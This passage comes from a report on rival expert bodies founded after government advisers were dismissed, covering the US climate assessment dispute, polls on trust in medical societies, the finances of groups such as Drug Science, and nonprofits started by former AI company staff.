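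People outside the group have also wanted reform. Patrick Brown wrote in the Breakthrough Journal that readers were right to see the assessment as a political document, and he wanted a version that both parties would find useful. A commentary in Columbia Gorge News praises the assessments for telling hard truths but argues that they have done much less to help people decide how to respond. Its author didn't expect Wielicki's appointment to fix that.

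The replacement is a poor remedy for selective reading, though some of these complaints may be fair. Five people who broadly agree are more likely than several hundred specialists to overlook awkward studies. The group wrote its report for Wright in two months, without peer review (ABC17 News). Scientists cited in the report said it distorted their findings, and dozens of researchers wrote a 450-page rebuttal. A court later ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law by assembling the group in secret. A sixth assessment by the same authors could still earn some trust if the National Academies reviewed the draft and the authors answered the criticisms in public.

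### A dispute about the worst case

On 25 August 2026 the administration proposed amending the fifth assessment, which remains the government's official one until a sixth replaces it. The amendment concerns two scenarios in which emissions keep rising steeply, RCP8.5 and a similar newer one. United Nations scientists had said earlier in the year that such a scenario was no longer plausible. President Trump celebrated with "GOOD RIDDANCE!", while many climate scientists pointed out that the growth of renewable energy was part of the reason and that serious risks remained (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

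The administration argues, according to The Daily Wire, that these scenarios began as stress tests for climate models and gradually became the future that officials planned for. Many of the fifth assessment's statements about damage rely on them, so agencies that use those statements may make bad decisions. This concern is reasonable, and Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, agrees that the very high scenarios are not the expected or business-as-usual future. He still wants the government to withdraw the amendment and address the question in a properly reviewed sixth assessment.

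The government's notice goes further than the point Kopp concedes. It tells agencies not to treat the worst case as likely or as "policy-relevant" (Frazin (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*), but an unlikely outcome can still matter for policy. Engineers design dams for floods that will probably never come, because a failure would do so much damage. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, defend planning for the worst case on similar grounds, and note that the amendment adds no warning to the most optimistic scenario. Their argument is weaker if no believable path leads to such high emissions. That question belongs in an assessment, though, and the notice doesn't identify who prepared and reviewed it, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration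 Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* complains.

### The regional reports of the 2000s

American scientists had filled a gap like this before. The first National Climate Assessment came out in 2000, and six years later the second had still not appeared. In the meantime, independent researchers wrote a series of regional assessments covering California, the Great Lakes, the Northeast and other areas. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which later convened the air pollution panel, led the work with the Ecological Society of America (Harvey, 2025, *Trump uprooted a major climate effort. Scientists are fighting back*).

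Those researchers assessed the evidence for particular places, which the US Climate Collection has not yet done. They made the job manageable by taking one region at a time. The 2026 overview paper also aims to encourage a network of smaller assessments, which states could start on without federal permission.

The regional reports didn't bring back the official one, though. Environmental groups sued the George W. Bush administration for missing the deadline, and MPR News reports that the lawsuit forced it to release an overdue assessment in 2008. Harvey dates the second National Climate Assessment itself to 2009.

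A similar lawsuit might achieve less now. The Act's description of the assessment doesn't specify which scientists must write it, and it doesn't require outside review. A court could order the government to publish something by late 2027, and the administration could comply with a report by Curry and her colleagues. Opponents would then have to argue that the report's contents didn't meet the Act's requirements, or that the government had broken its own rules on scientific quality. Either would be harder to prove than a missed deadline.

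### The nature assessment that carried on

Scientists have come closest to a full replacement with a different report, the first National Nature Assessment. President Biden ordered it in 2022 to describe the condition of the country's land, water and wildlife and what people get from them. Trump cancelled it in January 2025, when the authors were weeks away from submitting a full draft. Its director, Phil Levin of the University of Washington, set up an organisation called United by Nature to finish it.

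About a quarter of the authors were federal employees and had to leave. About 125 others stayed, and Levin recruited more. He also raised over $3 million, mostly from foundations, to pay for staff and a review by the National Academies. The Academies would have reviewed the government's version too (Einhorn, in *Nature Report, Killed by Trump, Is Released Independently*).

Levin had aimed to publish the final report, now called the Nature Record, in July 2026. The group released an 868-page draft for public comment that March, and by April it was planning to publish the final version by the end of the year instead (KNKX's *Trump canceled the National Nature Assessment. Scientists will publish it anyway* (2026)). The draft had 13 chapters, and the authors were waiting for comments before writing the two that would summarize the rest. The preliminary findings included an estimate that 34 percent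 of plant species and 40 percent of animal species are at risk of extinction.

Levin's authors had some advantages over the climate scientists. They had almost finished a draft when the government stopped them, whereas the climate authors were less than a year into a longer job. The nature report was also based on an executive order, which Trump could simply rescind, so the law does not require the government to produce its own version. The climate authors, however, may see the government publish an official sixth assessment with the same title and a very different message.

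### Hayhoe's objections

In July 2025, when little of the collection existed beyond its announcement, Hayhoe called it "incredibly useful and much-needed". But she told Harvey that a special journal issue could not replace the federal report, which she described as the most thoroughly reviewed climate document in the world after the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She cited the work of coordinating hundreds of authors, the cost of review, the production of graphics and translations, and the report's legal and federal role.

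| Document | Authors | Outside review | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth National Climate Assessment | Hundreds | Public comment and National Academies | Official, but the government wants to amend it |
| US Climate Collection overview paper | About 175 | Journal peer review | Published in September |
| Nature Record | About 125 original authors, plus new recruits | Public comment, with a National Academies review planned | Draft released in March |
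| Climate Working Group's energy department report | 5 | No peer review | Published in 2025 |

She was right about the collection, because journal referees check each paper separately and aren't responsible for making sure that the papers agree with each other or cover the whole country. However, the Nature Record suggests that the first two obstacles are practical. An outside group can keep a large team of volunteers together and pay for the same review the government would have used, although Hayhoe pointed out that the nature report needed fewer resources than a climate assessment.

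Former staff of the government's climate.gov site rebuilt it as Climate.us, which also hosts a copy of the fifth assessment. The copy keeps the 2023 findings easy to find after the administration took down the programme's website, but it doesn't update them.

Hayhoe's legal objection is still valid, because only the government can fulfil the duty Congress gave it, however good an outside report might be. She also doubted that federal agencies would use an outside report. They seem very unlikely to do so under an administration that is telling them to disregard parts of its own assessment.

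But much of the assessment's audience is outside the federal government. Costa Samaras of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on the overview paper, says state and local authorities need current data to protect people from floods and extreme heat. They could take it from an outside assessment if they trusted its authors. For now they have the 2023 edition, a growing number of journal papers and whatever their states produce.

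A future president could rehire the dismissed scientists and give them the overview paper as a starting point. That couldn't happen before January 2029, more than a year after the legal deadline, so the sixth National Climate Assessment will either come from the current administration or be late.

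## Does the public see such bodies as independent experts or as partisans?

People will use an outside climate assessment or an unofficial vaccine schedule only if they trust the experts who wrote it. Polls have found that more Americans would take advice from medical societies than from the government, and this is also true among Republicans. But there is almost no evidence on public trust in newly founded rivals such as Independent SAGE or the Vaccine Integrity Project.

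### Whose vaccine advice would people take?

In November 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,006 US adults whose recommendation they would accept if the AMA and the CDC disagreed about the safety of a vaccine. 35 percent chose the AMA and 16 percent chose the CDC. The center's *Stark Divide* (2026), a survey of 1,650 adults that February, found nearly the same result. It also found a bigger lead over the CDC for the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) on whether newborns should get the hepatitis B vaccine.

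In a March poll for the news site Axios, the polling company Ipsos (2026) asked a more general question about confidence in childhood vaccine guidance. People could answer that they trusted both organisations equally. Ipsos (2026) repeated the question in June.

| Poll | Subject | Outside body | Federal agency | Neither | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, November 2025 | Safety of a vaccine | AMA 35% | CDC 16% | 21% | 27% |
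| Annenberg, February 2026 | Safety of a vaccine | AMA 34% | CDC 15% | 17% | 34% |
| Annenberg, February 2026 | Hepatitis B vaccine for newborns | AAP 42% | CDC 11% | 16% | 32% |
| Annenberg, February 2026 | Causes of climate change | National Academy of Sciences 30% | EPA 14% | 20% | 36% |
| Ipsos, March 2026 | Childhood vaccines (23% trusted both equally) | AAP 35% | CDC 8% | 16% | 17% |
| Ipsos, June 2026 | Childhood vaccines (23% trusted both equally) | AAP 35% | CDC 10% | 14% | 17% |

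The outside body led every time but never won a majority. In November, nearly half of respondents said they would take neither side's advice or didn't know.

Republicans preferred the AMA to the CDC by 31 percent to 13, and Democrats by 43 to 18. Among people who picked one of the two, about 70 percent in each party chose the AMA. The parties differed mainly in that 32 percent of Republicans rejected both, compared with 8 percent of Democrats. These figures are rough because each party made up only part of a small sample.

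Age mattered more. Half of people aged 65 and over would have accepted the AMA's advice, while 13 percent would have accepted the CDC's. Among adults under 30, 24 percent would have accepted the CDC's advice and 19 percent the AMA's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The young adults' answer is odd because adults under 30 were the age group most likely to say that there is no link between infant vaccines and autism, and the CDC had just changed its website to say that studies had not ruled one out. These young adults probably hadn't noticed the change. Only 20 percent of all respondents could say which statement was on the CDC's site, and half weren't sure. Many people were therefore choosing between two familiar names without having compared their positions.

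In a later survey, in August 2026, Annenberg asked 1,904 adults about the positions themselves. International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 55 percent felt closer to the academy's statement on autism and 18 percent to the CDC's. The result at least partly reflects views on vaccines, since someone could agree with the academy on autism without thinking much about the academy.

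### Republicans trust Kennedy more than the AMA

People may prefer the AMA to the CDC while trusting neither very much. When KFF (2025) asked 1,334 adults in September 2025 how much they trusted each source for reliable information about vaccines, the gap between the parties was much wider.

| Source of vaccine information | Democrats who trust it | Republicans who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own doctor | 95% | 75% |
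| AAP (parents only) | 89% | 54% |
| AMA | 83% | 47% |
| CDC | 64% | 39% |
| Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | 13% | 67% |

Republicans trusted Kennedy much more than the AMA, so if a pollster asked them to choose between the two, most would probably choose him. Annenberg's question left him out, even though he is the person the medical societies are arguing with.

The societies' lead may also result as much from falling trust in the CDC as from anything the societies did. The share of people confident that the CDC provides trustworthy health information fell from 76 percent in February 2024 to 67 percent a year later and 60 percent in February 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

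Two 2026 polls, taken about two months apart, differ on which party trusts the CDC more. The de Beaumont Foundation (2026), a public health charity, polled 2,205 adults in the spring with Harvard's public health school. It found that trust in the CDC's recommendations had fallen in a year from 92 percent to 34 among Democrats and risen from 63 to 67 among Republicans. In January, however, KFF (2026) found that Democrats still trusted the CDC on vaccines more than Republicans did, by 55 percent to 43.

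The polls' results may differ partly because of the order of the questions. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg centre, says in *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026) that de Beaumont first asked two openly political questions about the periods before and during the Trump administration. She said this made partisan answers to the next question more likely. The polls also used different wording, as de Beaumont asked about health recommendations in general.

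The same thing could easily happen in a poll about a rival advisory body. A pollster who introduces the members as "scientists dismissed by the health secretary" will probably get more partisan answers than one who calls them "university researchers", even though both descriptions are true.

### The question nobody has asked

All the outside bodies in these polls are old and well known. The AMA dates from 1847 and the National Academy of Sciences from 1863, and for decades the societies mostly agreed with the government. People may trust them only because they grew up with the names. A body that a sacked adviser set up last year does not have that familiarity.

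No published poll seems to have asked people whether they trust the Vaccine Integrity Project, Independent SAGE, Drug Science or the Climate Council. The closest is a late 2025 survey on hepatitis B by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* cites the Vaccine Integrity Project's review of more than 400 studies, but the pollsters asked about the vaccine, not the project. Most respondents had probably never heard of the project.

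Two survey findings give some indirect reason for optimism. In Annenberg's February survey, 67 percent of people had confidence in the career scientists at federal health agencies, but only 43 percent had confidence in the agencies' leaders. Much of the public evidently distinguishes the scientists from the politicians above them, so a scientist who falls out with a minister need not lose the public's respect. In January, KFF found that only 34 percent had at least some confidence in federal health agencies to act without outside interference, so a body with a believable claim to independence would offer something most people think the government lacks.

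However, people can want independent advice and still doubt that a particular group provides it. Someone who dislikes the drug industry may distrust a medical society that takes the industry's money, and a Republican may assume that academics vote Democrat. To find out how people see a particular body, a pollster would have to ask separately whether they have heard of it, whether they think it is competent, and whether they think it favours a party.

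### Scientists, officials and voters

Scientists and the public can see a rival body very differently. Scientists have received the Vaccine Integrity Project well. Its hepatitis B review appeared in *Pediatrics* in 2026, and the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) issued a press release about it. This is a good sign of professional acceptance, although the academy publishes the journal and was already using the project's work. Independent SAGE divided scientists much more, partly because it campaigned for particular policies.

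Officials have split largely along party lines. Most states that have departed from federal advice on childhood vaccines are Democratic, according to KFF (2026), while some Republican-led states, including Florida and Idaho, have moved to loosen their school vaccine requirements.

Republican voters preferred the AMA's advice to the CDC's by more than two to one, but few Republican state governments have followed that preference. A governor risks more by openly contradicting a president of the same party than a voter does by answering a survey. Some Republicans who would listen to a medical society themselves also apparently don't want their state to overrule the federal government. In KFF's 2025 poll, only 28 percent of Republicans supported states recommending vaccines that federal agencies don't recommend, compared with 64 percent of Democrats.

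People can also trust a society without knowing or accepting what it recommends. About half of parents wrongly believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children, according to a poll KFF (2026) published in October. Yet most parents trust paediatricians, whose own schedule does not spread the doses out in this way.

### Does taking a position cost scientists trust?

Polls can't show whether advocacy changes what people think of a scientist, because people who dislike the advocacy may have disliked the scientist already. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see different versions of the same expert.

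*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,235 US adults. Each person read one of six social media posts by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from one that only gave information to ones that called for a specific policy. People rated the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions. His rating fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from existing power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

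This is reassuring for scientists who want to speak out, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If its six groups were equal in size, each had about 206 people. A study of that size will often fail to detect a difference smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, and such a difference could still matter to a body that depends on its reputation.

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, the economist Floyd Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans and showed some of them the endorsement, as he reports in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't. They were also substantially less likely to ask for its articles on how well Covid-19 vaccines worked, and they trusted scientists in general less.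 Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

For *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked about 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose online posts ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. People rated the neutral academics as the most credible. Credibility fell steadily as the posts became more political in either direction, and it fell most among people with opposing political views.

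The results of these experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested different behaviour. A climate scientist who wants to limit carbon dioxide is recommending something close to his own subject, and readers probably expect it. A journal that endorses a candidate sides against about half the electorate. The nuclear result fits this explanation less well, because nuclear power is also a climate policy. The recommendation may have surprised readers who expected a climate scientist to prefer something else, or many readers may have disliked nuclear power.

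Zhang reported results for Trump and Biden supporters separately. A single average would have made the damage look much smaller, so a rival advisory body that wants to reach the whole country should look at its critics' opinion of it as well as its overall rating.

On this evidence, a body that recommends a vaccine or an air pollution limit is probably taking a small risk. The Climate Council's advertisements in the 2025 Australian election look much more like *Nature*'s endorsement. Independent SAGE is harder to classify, because it backed no party but spent much of its time criticising one government. None of these experiments tested an organisation founded by dismissed advisers, whose quarrel with a minister is already public before they publish anything.

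People say they accept advocacy in principle. Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that only 23 percent thought scientists should not actively advocate specific policies. But people who approve of advocacy in general can easily think less of a scientist who advocates something they oppose.

### Should dismissed experts speak out?

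Ulf Büntgen, a Cambridge geographer, argues in *The importance of distinguishing climate science from climate activism* (2024) that scholars should not have a prior interest in the outcome of their studies, and he worries about climate scientists becoming activists. People who share this worry often add that trust is easy to lose and very hard to regain, so scientists who use their standing to win a current argument may not have it in the next emergency.

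In *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024) don't accept that scientists were ever neutral in the way Büntgen wants, and they argue that scientists can be open about their values and still do rigorous research. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors defended their endorsement on the related grounds that inaction also does harm, an argument that in its strong form treats silence as a political act.

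When the CDC changed its autism page, for example, the AMA responded that decades of studies show no link between vaccines and autism. The Infectious Diseases Society of America called the change "reckless and harmful" and said politics was driving it. If the two societies had kept quiet to protect their reputations, parents who checked the CDC's website would have had less reason to doubt it, and that would have helped Kennedy whether or not the societies intended it.

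Speaking out doesn't seem to have hurt the societies much with the public as a whole. The AMA kept criticising the government between November and February, and its share in Annenberg's question went from 35 percent to 34. The academy won a court ruling against Kennedy between the two Ipsos polls and stayed at 35 percent. But a rise among Democrats could have offset a fall among Republicans in these totals. The societies had also been criticising Kennedy for months before the first of these polls, so any damage may have come earlier.

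KFF's polls offer some support for the idea that trust is hard to regain. The share of Republicans who trusted the CDC on vaccines hardly rose after their own side took charge. It was 40 percent in September 2023, 39 percent two years later, under a Republican president and a health secretary most of them trusted, and 43 percent in January 2026. The polls don't show that the loss is permanent, and none of the three experiments followed people for long enough to see whether they forgave the scientist or the journal.

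People may also stop listening to anyone, a risk that neither argument fully covers. Peter Chin-Hong, an infectious disease doctor in San Francisco, told Scientific American that he was glad most people were listening to health professionals, but he regretted that there was now "a chorus of opinions" and thought people were confused. The third of Republicans who would accept advice from neither the AMA nor the CDC may be an early sign that some people have stopped listening.

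On balance, dismissed experts should correct false claims publicly and can risk recommending policies in their own field, but they should stay out of elections. The evidence is strongest on elections, and endorsing a candidate adds nothing to a review of vaccine safety. Staying out won't fully protect them from looking partisan, because a minister's supporters may treat any contradiction of the minister as an attack from the other party.

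The Vaccine Integrity Project partly avoids this problem because it works mainly through medical societies and the doctors who use their guidance. Three-quarters of Republicans trust their family doctor on vaccines, so a Republican patient who distrusts the AMA and has never heard of the project may still accept its findings from a doctor. Independent SAGE spoke to the public directly, so its reputation mattered much more.

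## Who pays for these bodies, who houses them, and how long do they last?

Most of the experts in these bodies are unpaid, but somebody has to pay the staff who search the literature, organise meetings and answer reporters. The money and labour have come mainly from four sources: a single rich donor, thousands of small donors, charitable foundations, and scientists working unpaid with help from an existing organisation. Drug Science has also been funded largely by companies with a stake in its subject.

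| Body | Years active | Host | Main funder | Annual income | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Science | 2010– | Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, then its own charity | Toby Jackson, then cannabis companies, now grants and donations | £380,127 (2024–25) | Working, but much smaller |
| Climate Council | 2013– | None | Public donors | A$9.0 million (2024–25) | Campaign group |
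| Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel | 2019–20 | Union of Concerned Scientists | Its host, with unpaid members | – | Finished |
| Independent SAGE | 2020–23 | None, but The Citizens ran its events and media | Unpaid members and The Citizens' donors | – | Dormant |
| Vaccine Integrity Project | 2025– | University of Minnesota | Alumbra, a foundation, at the start | – | Working |
| US Climate Collection | 2025– | Two scientific societies | Its hosts, with unpaid authors | – | Working |
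| United by Nature | 2025– | None | Foundations | Over $3 million in total | Working on its final report |

### One rich donor and a borrowed home

When David Nutt launched his drugs committee in January 2010, the hedge fund manager Toby Jackson promised it £150,000 a year. Nutt told Corbyn that the funding was secure for three years, and he hoped the public would add to it. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which first housed the committee, said the money came with "no strings attached".

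Jackson's pledge let Nutt start less than three months after his dismissal. The Centre already had a legal identity and an office, so he did not need to set up a charity first. The Centre also took a political risk by hosting him, and in its account of those weeks it recalls "a degree of ambivalence, indeed fear," among some of its partner organisations. A host that relied on Home Office contracts might have refused.

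However, the committee now depended on one man's continued generosity. It became a charity in its own right on 11 January 2013, about three years after its launch, first as ISCD Ltd and later as Drugscience Ltd. The Charity Commission's *Governance DRUGSCIENCE LTD* shows that the regulator struck it off in December 2015, giving the reason "Does not operate", and re-registered it four weeks later. That may have been only a lapse in paperwork, since the European version of the drug ranking came out the same year. But by June 2019 the charity had £7,367 left, according to Drugscience's *Annual report and financial statements* (2021), which was less than three weeks' funding at the rate Jackson had once pledged.

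### The cannabis companies

Drug Science recovered by setting up Project Twenty21 (T21), its registry of patients taking prescribed cannabis. This table shows the charity's finances in thousands of pounds. The registry column counts only money the charity had to spend on T21.

| Year to June | Total income | Income for the registry | Spending | Funds at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 672 | up to 407 | 454 | 226 |
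| 2021 | 622 | 317 | 552 | 295 |
| 2022 | 999 | 502 | 692 | 602 |
| 2023 | 916 | 261 | 707 | 811 |
| 2024 | 705 | 3 | 568 | 947 |
| 2025 | 380 | 17 | 636 | 692 |

In the first of these years, 97 percent of the income came from grants listed in the accounts as "educational grants". Drugscience's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) gives a better idea of where such money came from. The registry's commercial partners paid £1.6 million over its first three years, probably well over half of the charity's income in that period.

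The partners' contracts ran out in late 2022. The charity renewed all but one and signed up three more companies, but it asked each for less because it had already covered the cost of setting up the registry. The cannabis industry then had a difficult period. According to Drugscience's *Unaudited Financial Statements 30 June 2024* (2024), several companies that owed the charity money went into administration, and the trustees resorted to debt collection. An employee who worked on building its supporter base resigned because of the charity's financial problems.

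Drug Science advertised for sponsors for T21 and called its continuation "essential". But the registry stopped collecting data at the end of 2024, according to Drug Science's *About T21*. It had kept running for about a year after most of its funding ended because the charity had saved some of the earlier money.

### Can a charity take industry money and stay independent?

Drug Science says that it provides evidence "free from political or commercial influence". The claim about political influence is easy to believe, because the Charity Commission's *Financial history DRUGSCIENCE LTD* lists no income from government grants or contracts between 2020 and 2024.

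The commercial funding is harder to accept because cannabis companies were paying for data on whether products like theirs work, and the charity hoped to use the data to persuade the National Health Service to buy them. Patients who joined the registry got a discount on the products. T21 had no comparison group, and only about 2,500 of its more than 4,500 patients had completed even one follow-up appointment. Weak data leave a lot to the researchers' judgement, so their funding matters more. The charity's chief medical officer, Mike Barnes, also chairs the Cannabis Industry Council, which worked with Drug Science on a study of the economics of cannabis for chronic pain.

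Drug Science also campaigns, and it stands to gain work from the reforms it recommends. In its accounts, it describes itself as "active lobbyists for parliamentary change". When a government relaxes a drug law, doctors need data on the newly legal treatment, and the charity can offer to collect them. It did so after Britain legalised medical cannabis. It also helped an Australian charity argue for legal treatment with MDMA and psilocybin, and after the Australian government agreed in February 2023, Drug Science proposed running a patient registry there too. Its scientists may sincerely favour both changes, and Nutt wanted the cannabis law relaxed long before any company paid for T21.

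It has several safeguards:

- Its trustees make decisions under a conflicts-of-interest policy, and the charity doesn't pay them.
- Several competing companies paid for the registry, so no single one could have shut it down by leaving.
- A separate company, Drug Science Trading, does consultancy for cannabis and psychedelics businesses.
- The researchers publish in peer-reviewed journals.

These measures help, but they don't make the charity independent of the industry. The companies competed, but all wanted doctors to prescribe more cannabis. The trading company gives its whole surplus to the charity, so the charity still benefits when the consultancy does well. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview DRUGSCIENCE LTD* notes that at least one trustee is also a director of a subsidiary. The charity's own journal published one of the main papers on T21 patients' results, and the charity's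 acting chief executive co-wrote that paper and now co-edits the journal.

The accounts contain no sign that a company altered a result, and they also disclose failures. The charity was an investigator site for a trial of cannabis oil for long covid, sponsored by the company Bod, and it reported that the medicines regulator's inspectors had made two "critical" findings. The trial stopped early because of problems supplying the oil, with 12 patients instead of the planned 30. Bod was later among the companies behind on their payments for T21.

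Drug Science could answer much of the criticism by publishing how much each company pays and letting outside statisticians analyse the registry. Its accounts name many of the partners but give only their combined payments. The trustees seem to recognise the underlying problem, since they write that they are still looking for income "not dependent on a particular sector alone".

### From cannabis to psychedelics

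So far the charity has mostly moved from one sector to another. In the year to June 2025, two psychedelics projects brought in about £183,000, nearly half its total income, according to Drugscience's *Unaudited Financial Statements 30 June 2025* (2025). One is a working group of scientists, patients' advocates and industry representatives, and the other is an alliance that lobbies European Union institutions. The accounts don't show who paid for either, so the money may not all have come from companies. But the charity has worked with psychedelics businesses. In 2021 it was helping one, HAVN, to import a product and apply for a fast-track route to a British licence.

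The charity could not readily spend all of the £692,008 it held in reserves in June 2025, because £420,837 of that was owed by other companies in its group, presumably its own trading subsidiary. It had £288,921 in cash and had just run a deficit of £255,395, so another deficit that size would use up nearly all the cash unless the subsidiary paid what it owed. The staff had shrunk from seven to three in two years.

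The trustees aim to keep £160,000 in reserve, which they describe as two years' core costs. They have used the same figure since at least 2021. It would have covered three months of the charity's spending in 2024–25, or less than a year of its three employees' pay and pensions. Still, when the trustees approved the accounts in May 2026, they saw no material uncertainty about whether the charity could continue operating.

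### Small donors

A body with thousands of small donors can risk annoying any one of them. The Climate Council has built an income of A$9 million a year from a crowdfunding appeal, but it still has to keep its supporters as a group interested. That is easier for a campaigning organisation than for a committee that writes careful reviews.

Drug Science has tried the same approach with much less success. One Christmas campaign offered supporters a free bottle of a drink called Sentia and brought in almost 150 donors giving £5 or more a month. The charity would need over 8,000 donors at £5 a month to replace what the registry earned in its best year. The Climate Council started with a famous leader and a week of national news about its predecessor's abolition, and most rival bodies can't count on either.

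Small donations are more useful to a body with few costs. Crowdfunding by The Citizens helped pay for Independent SAGE's broadcasts, and the group's academic members also gave small sums.

### Foundations and a university

Alumbra, a foundation established by the Walmart heiress Christy Walton, supported the launch of the Vaccine Integrity Project. The project acknowledges this in its planning report but does not give the amount, and it has since said only that philanthropy pays for its reviews. A foundation with one founder is not very different from an individual donor like Toby Jackson. It can pay for a professional staff quickly, but the project then has to worry about whether the foundation will renew the grant.

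The University of Minnesota gave the project an existing organisation, its infectious disease centre, CIDRAP. The centre dates from 2001 and its website gets more than five million page views a year, so the project had staff, a news service and an audience from the first day. A new charity would have needed years to build these.

The Vaccine Integrity Project's host also makes its finances harder to see. Drug Science is a charity in its own right, so it has to file public accounts, which show that it spent £255,395 more than it received. The project is part of a much larger university and publishes no equivalent, so outsiders can't tell how many more autumns of reviews it can fund. It could voluntarily publish its grants and yearly spending, which would also help it answer critics who ask who is behind it.

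American research universities rely heavily on federal grants, so an administration could put pressure on the project through its host university without touching its donors. People whom the project consulted in May 2025 worried that the government might retaliate against any single organisation that became too visible. They suggested "strength in numbers", and the project's later partnership with the medical societies provides some of that.

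Foundations are probably best suited to funding projects with a definite end. United by Nature raised $3 million, mostly from foundations, to finish the cancelled nature assessment. That sum is the best available guide to the cost of an outside climate assessment, though Katharine Hayhoe thought it would need more.

### Unpaid work still costs something

No budget for the US Climate Collection seems to be public. The two societies behind it already had journals, editors and a peer review system, so they could start it within days after the government dismissed the climate authors. The Union of Concerned Scientists likewise gave the air pollution panel a venue and organisers. Such a body needs little new money but depends on its host's priorities and its members' spare time.

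If ten members of Independent SAGE had each given five hours a week from May 2020 to December 2023, they would have worked more than 9,000 hours in total, or over five years of full-time work for one person. Most members had university salaries, so their employers, and the taxpayers who help fund British universities, were in effect subsidising the group.

Volunteers also get tired or busy. Of the 12 people Independent SAGE lists as joining in May 2020, six had left by the time it stopped its regular work, though at least one of them, Allyson Pollock, did not leave for lack of time. Three members took sabbaticals of between three months and a year. Losing a volunteer like Bob Hawkins, who helped produce the charts for the weekly briefings for three years, can be as serious for an unpaid group as losing a grant.

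### Finishing the job or finding another

How long a body lasts depends a good deal on whether its task has an end. The air pollution panel had to review one set of evidence and recommend two limits. Once it had done that and argued for its advice in public, its members could go back to their ordinary jobs. Independent SAGE was responding to an emergency, and when public interest in Covid-19 faded, it could stop without laying off a staff of scientists. United by Nature could close after publishing its report without having failed.

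A permanent organisation has rent and salaries to pay after its first job is done. Nutt's committee published its famous ranking within a year, but the charity grew only when it found cannabis companies that wanted a registry. The Climate Council met the same need by campaigning, which its donors were willing to support. Both organisations grew in directions that funders would pay for, though the new work also suited the founders' convictions, so money was not the only cause.

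Lasting longer therefore isn't always a sign of success. Drug Science has lasted almost 17 years, but for much of that time its largest activity was something the official drugs council had never done. The air panel lasted about a year and stuck to the question it was set up to answer.

The Vaccine Integrity Project falls in between. The people it consulted in 2025 disagreed about whether the country needed a temporary or a lasting replacement for federal vaccine advice. Its reviews go out of date every autumn, so it has to keep raising money for as long as ACIP is not functioning, and its organisers can't control how long that will be. Their study of how to rebuild the official committee suggests that they want to hand the work back. They could make that more likely by announcing now what a restored ACIP would have to do before the project stops its reviews, and by asking donors to fund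 an orderly closure as well as continued work.

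## What outside institutions have people leaving AI companies founded?

Unlike government scientists who set up rival bodies, people who leave AI companies mostly have nothing like an official committee to copy. The companies test their own systems for dangerous abilities and decide how much to publish, so former staff who want to do this work outside are trying to check testing that began as private.

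Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded three of the best-known nonprofits in this field, and a former Google researcher founded a fourth. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes a field in which many nonprofits and companies are appearing and starting or dropping projects.

| Institution | Founder and former employer | Start | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Timnit Gebru, Google | December 2021 | $3.7 million from foundations at launch | Research on AI's effects on communities |
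| Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) | Beth Barnes, OpenAI | 2022; independent since December 2023 | Donations | Measuring what AI systems can do |
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | October 2024 | One fund and one large donor | Forecasts |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | 2025; public launch January 2026 | $7.5 million raised by launch | Proposed standards for audits |

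### Pushed out, walked out or moved on

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she and her managers fell out over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that she had set conditions for staying and that it had accepted her resignation. She says Google fired her. Either way, she didn't choose the date she left. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) and The Hindu both use "fired", while DAIR's launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*, refers to her "ouster".

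She opened DAIR exactly a year later, to do research away from incentives that put profit ahead of ethics. Its first host was the nonprofit Code for Science and Society. An early project used satellite images to study segregated neighbourhoods in South Africa. It suggested that in one region with many poor residents, most of the land vacant in 2011 had become housing for wealthy people by 2017, according to Tech Brew (2021). This project is independent research more than a check on any company's safety claims, although SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that the institute also planned to study big technology companies' services critically.

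Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in protest in April 2024 after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as he puts it on the AI Futures Project's blog. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.

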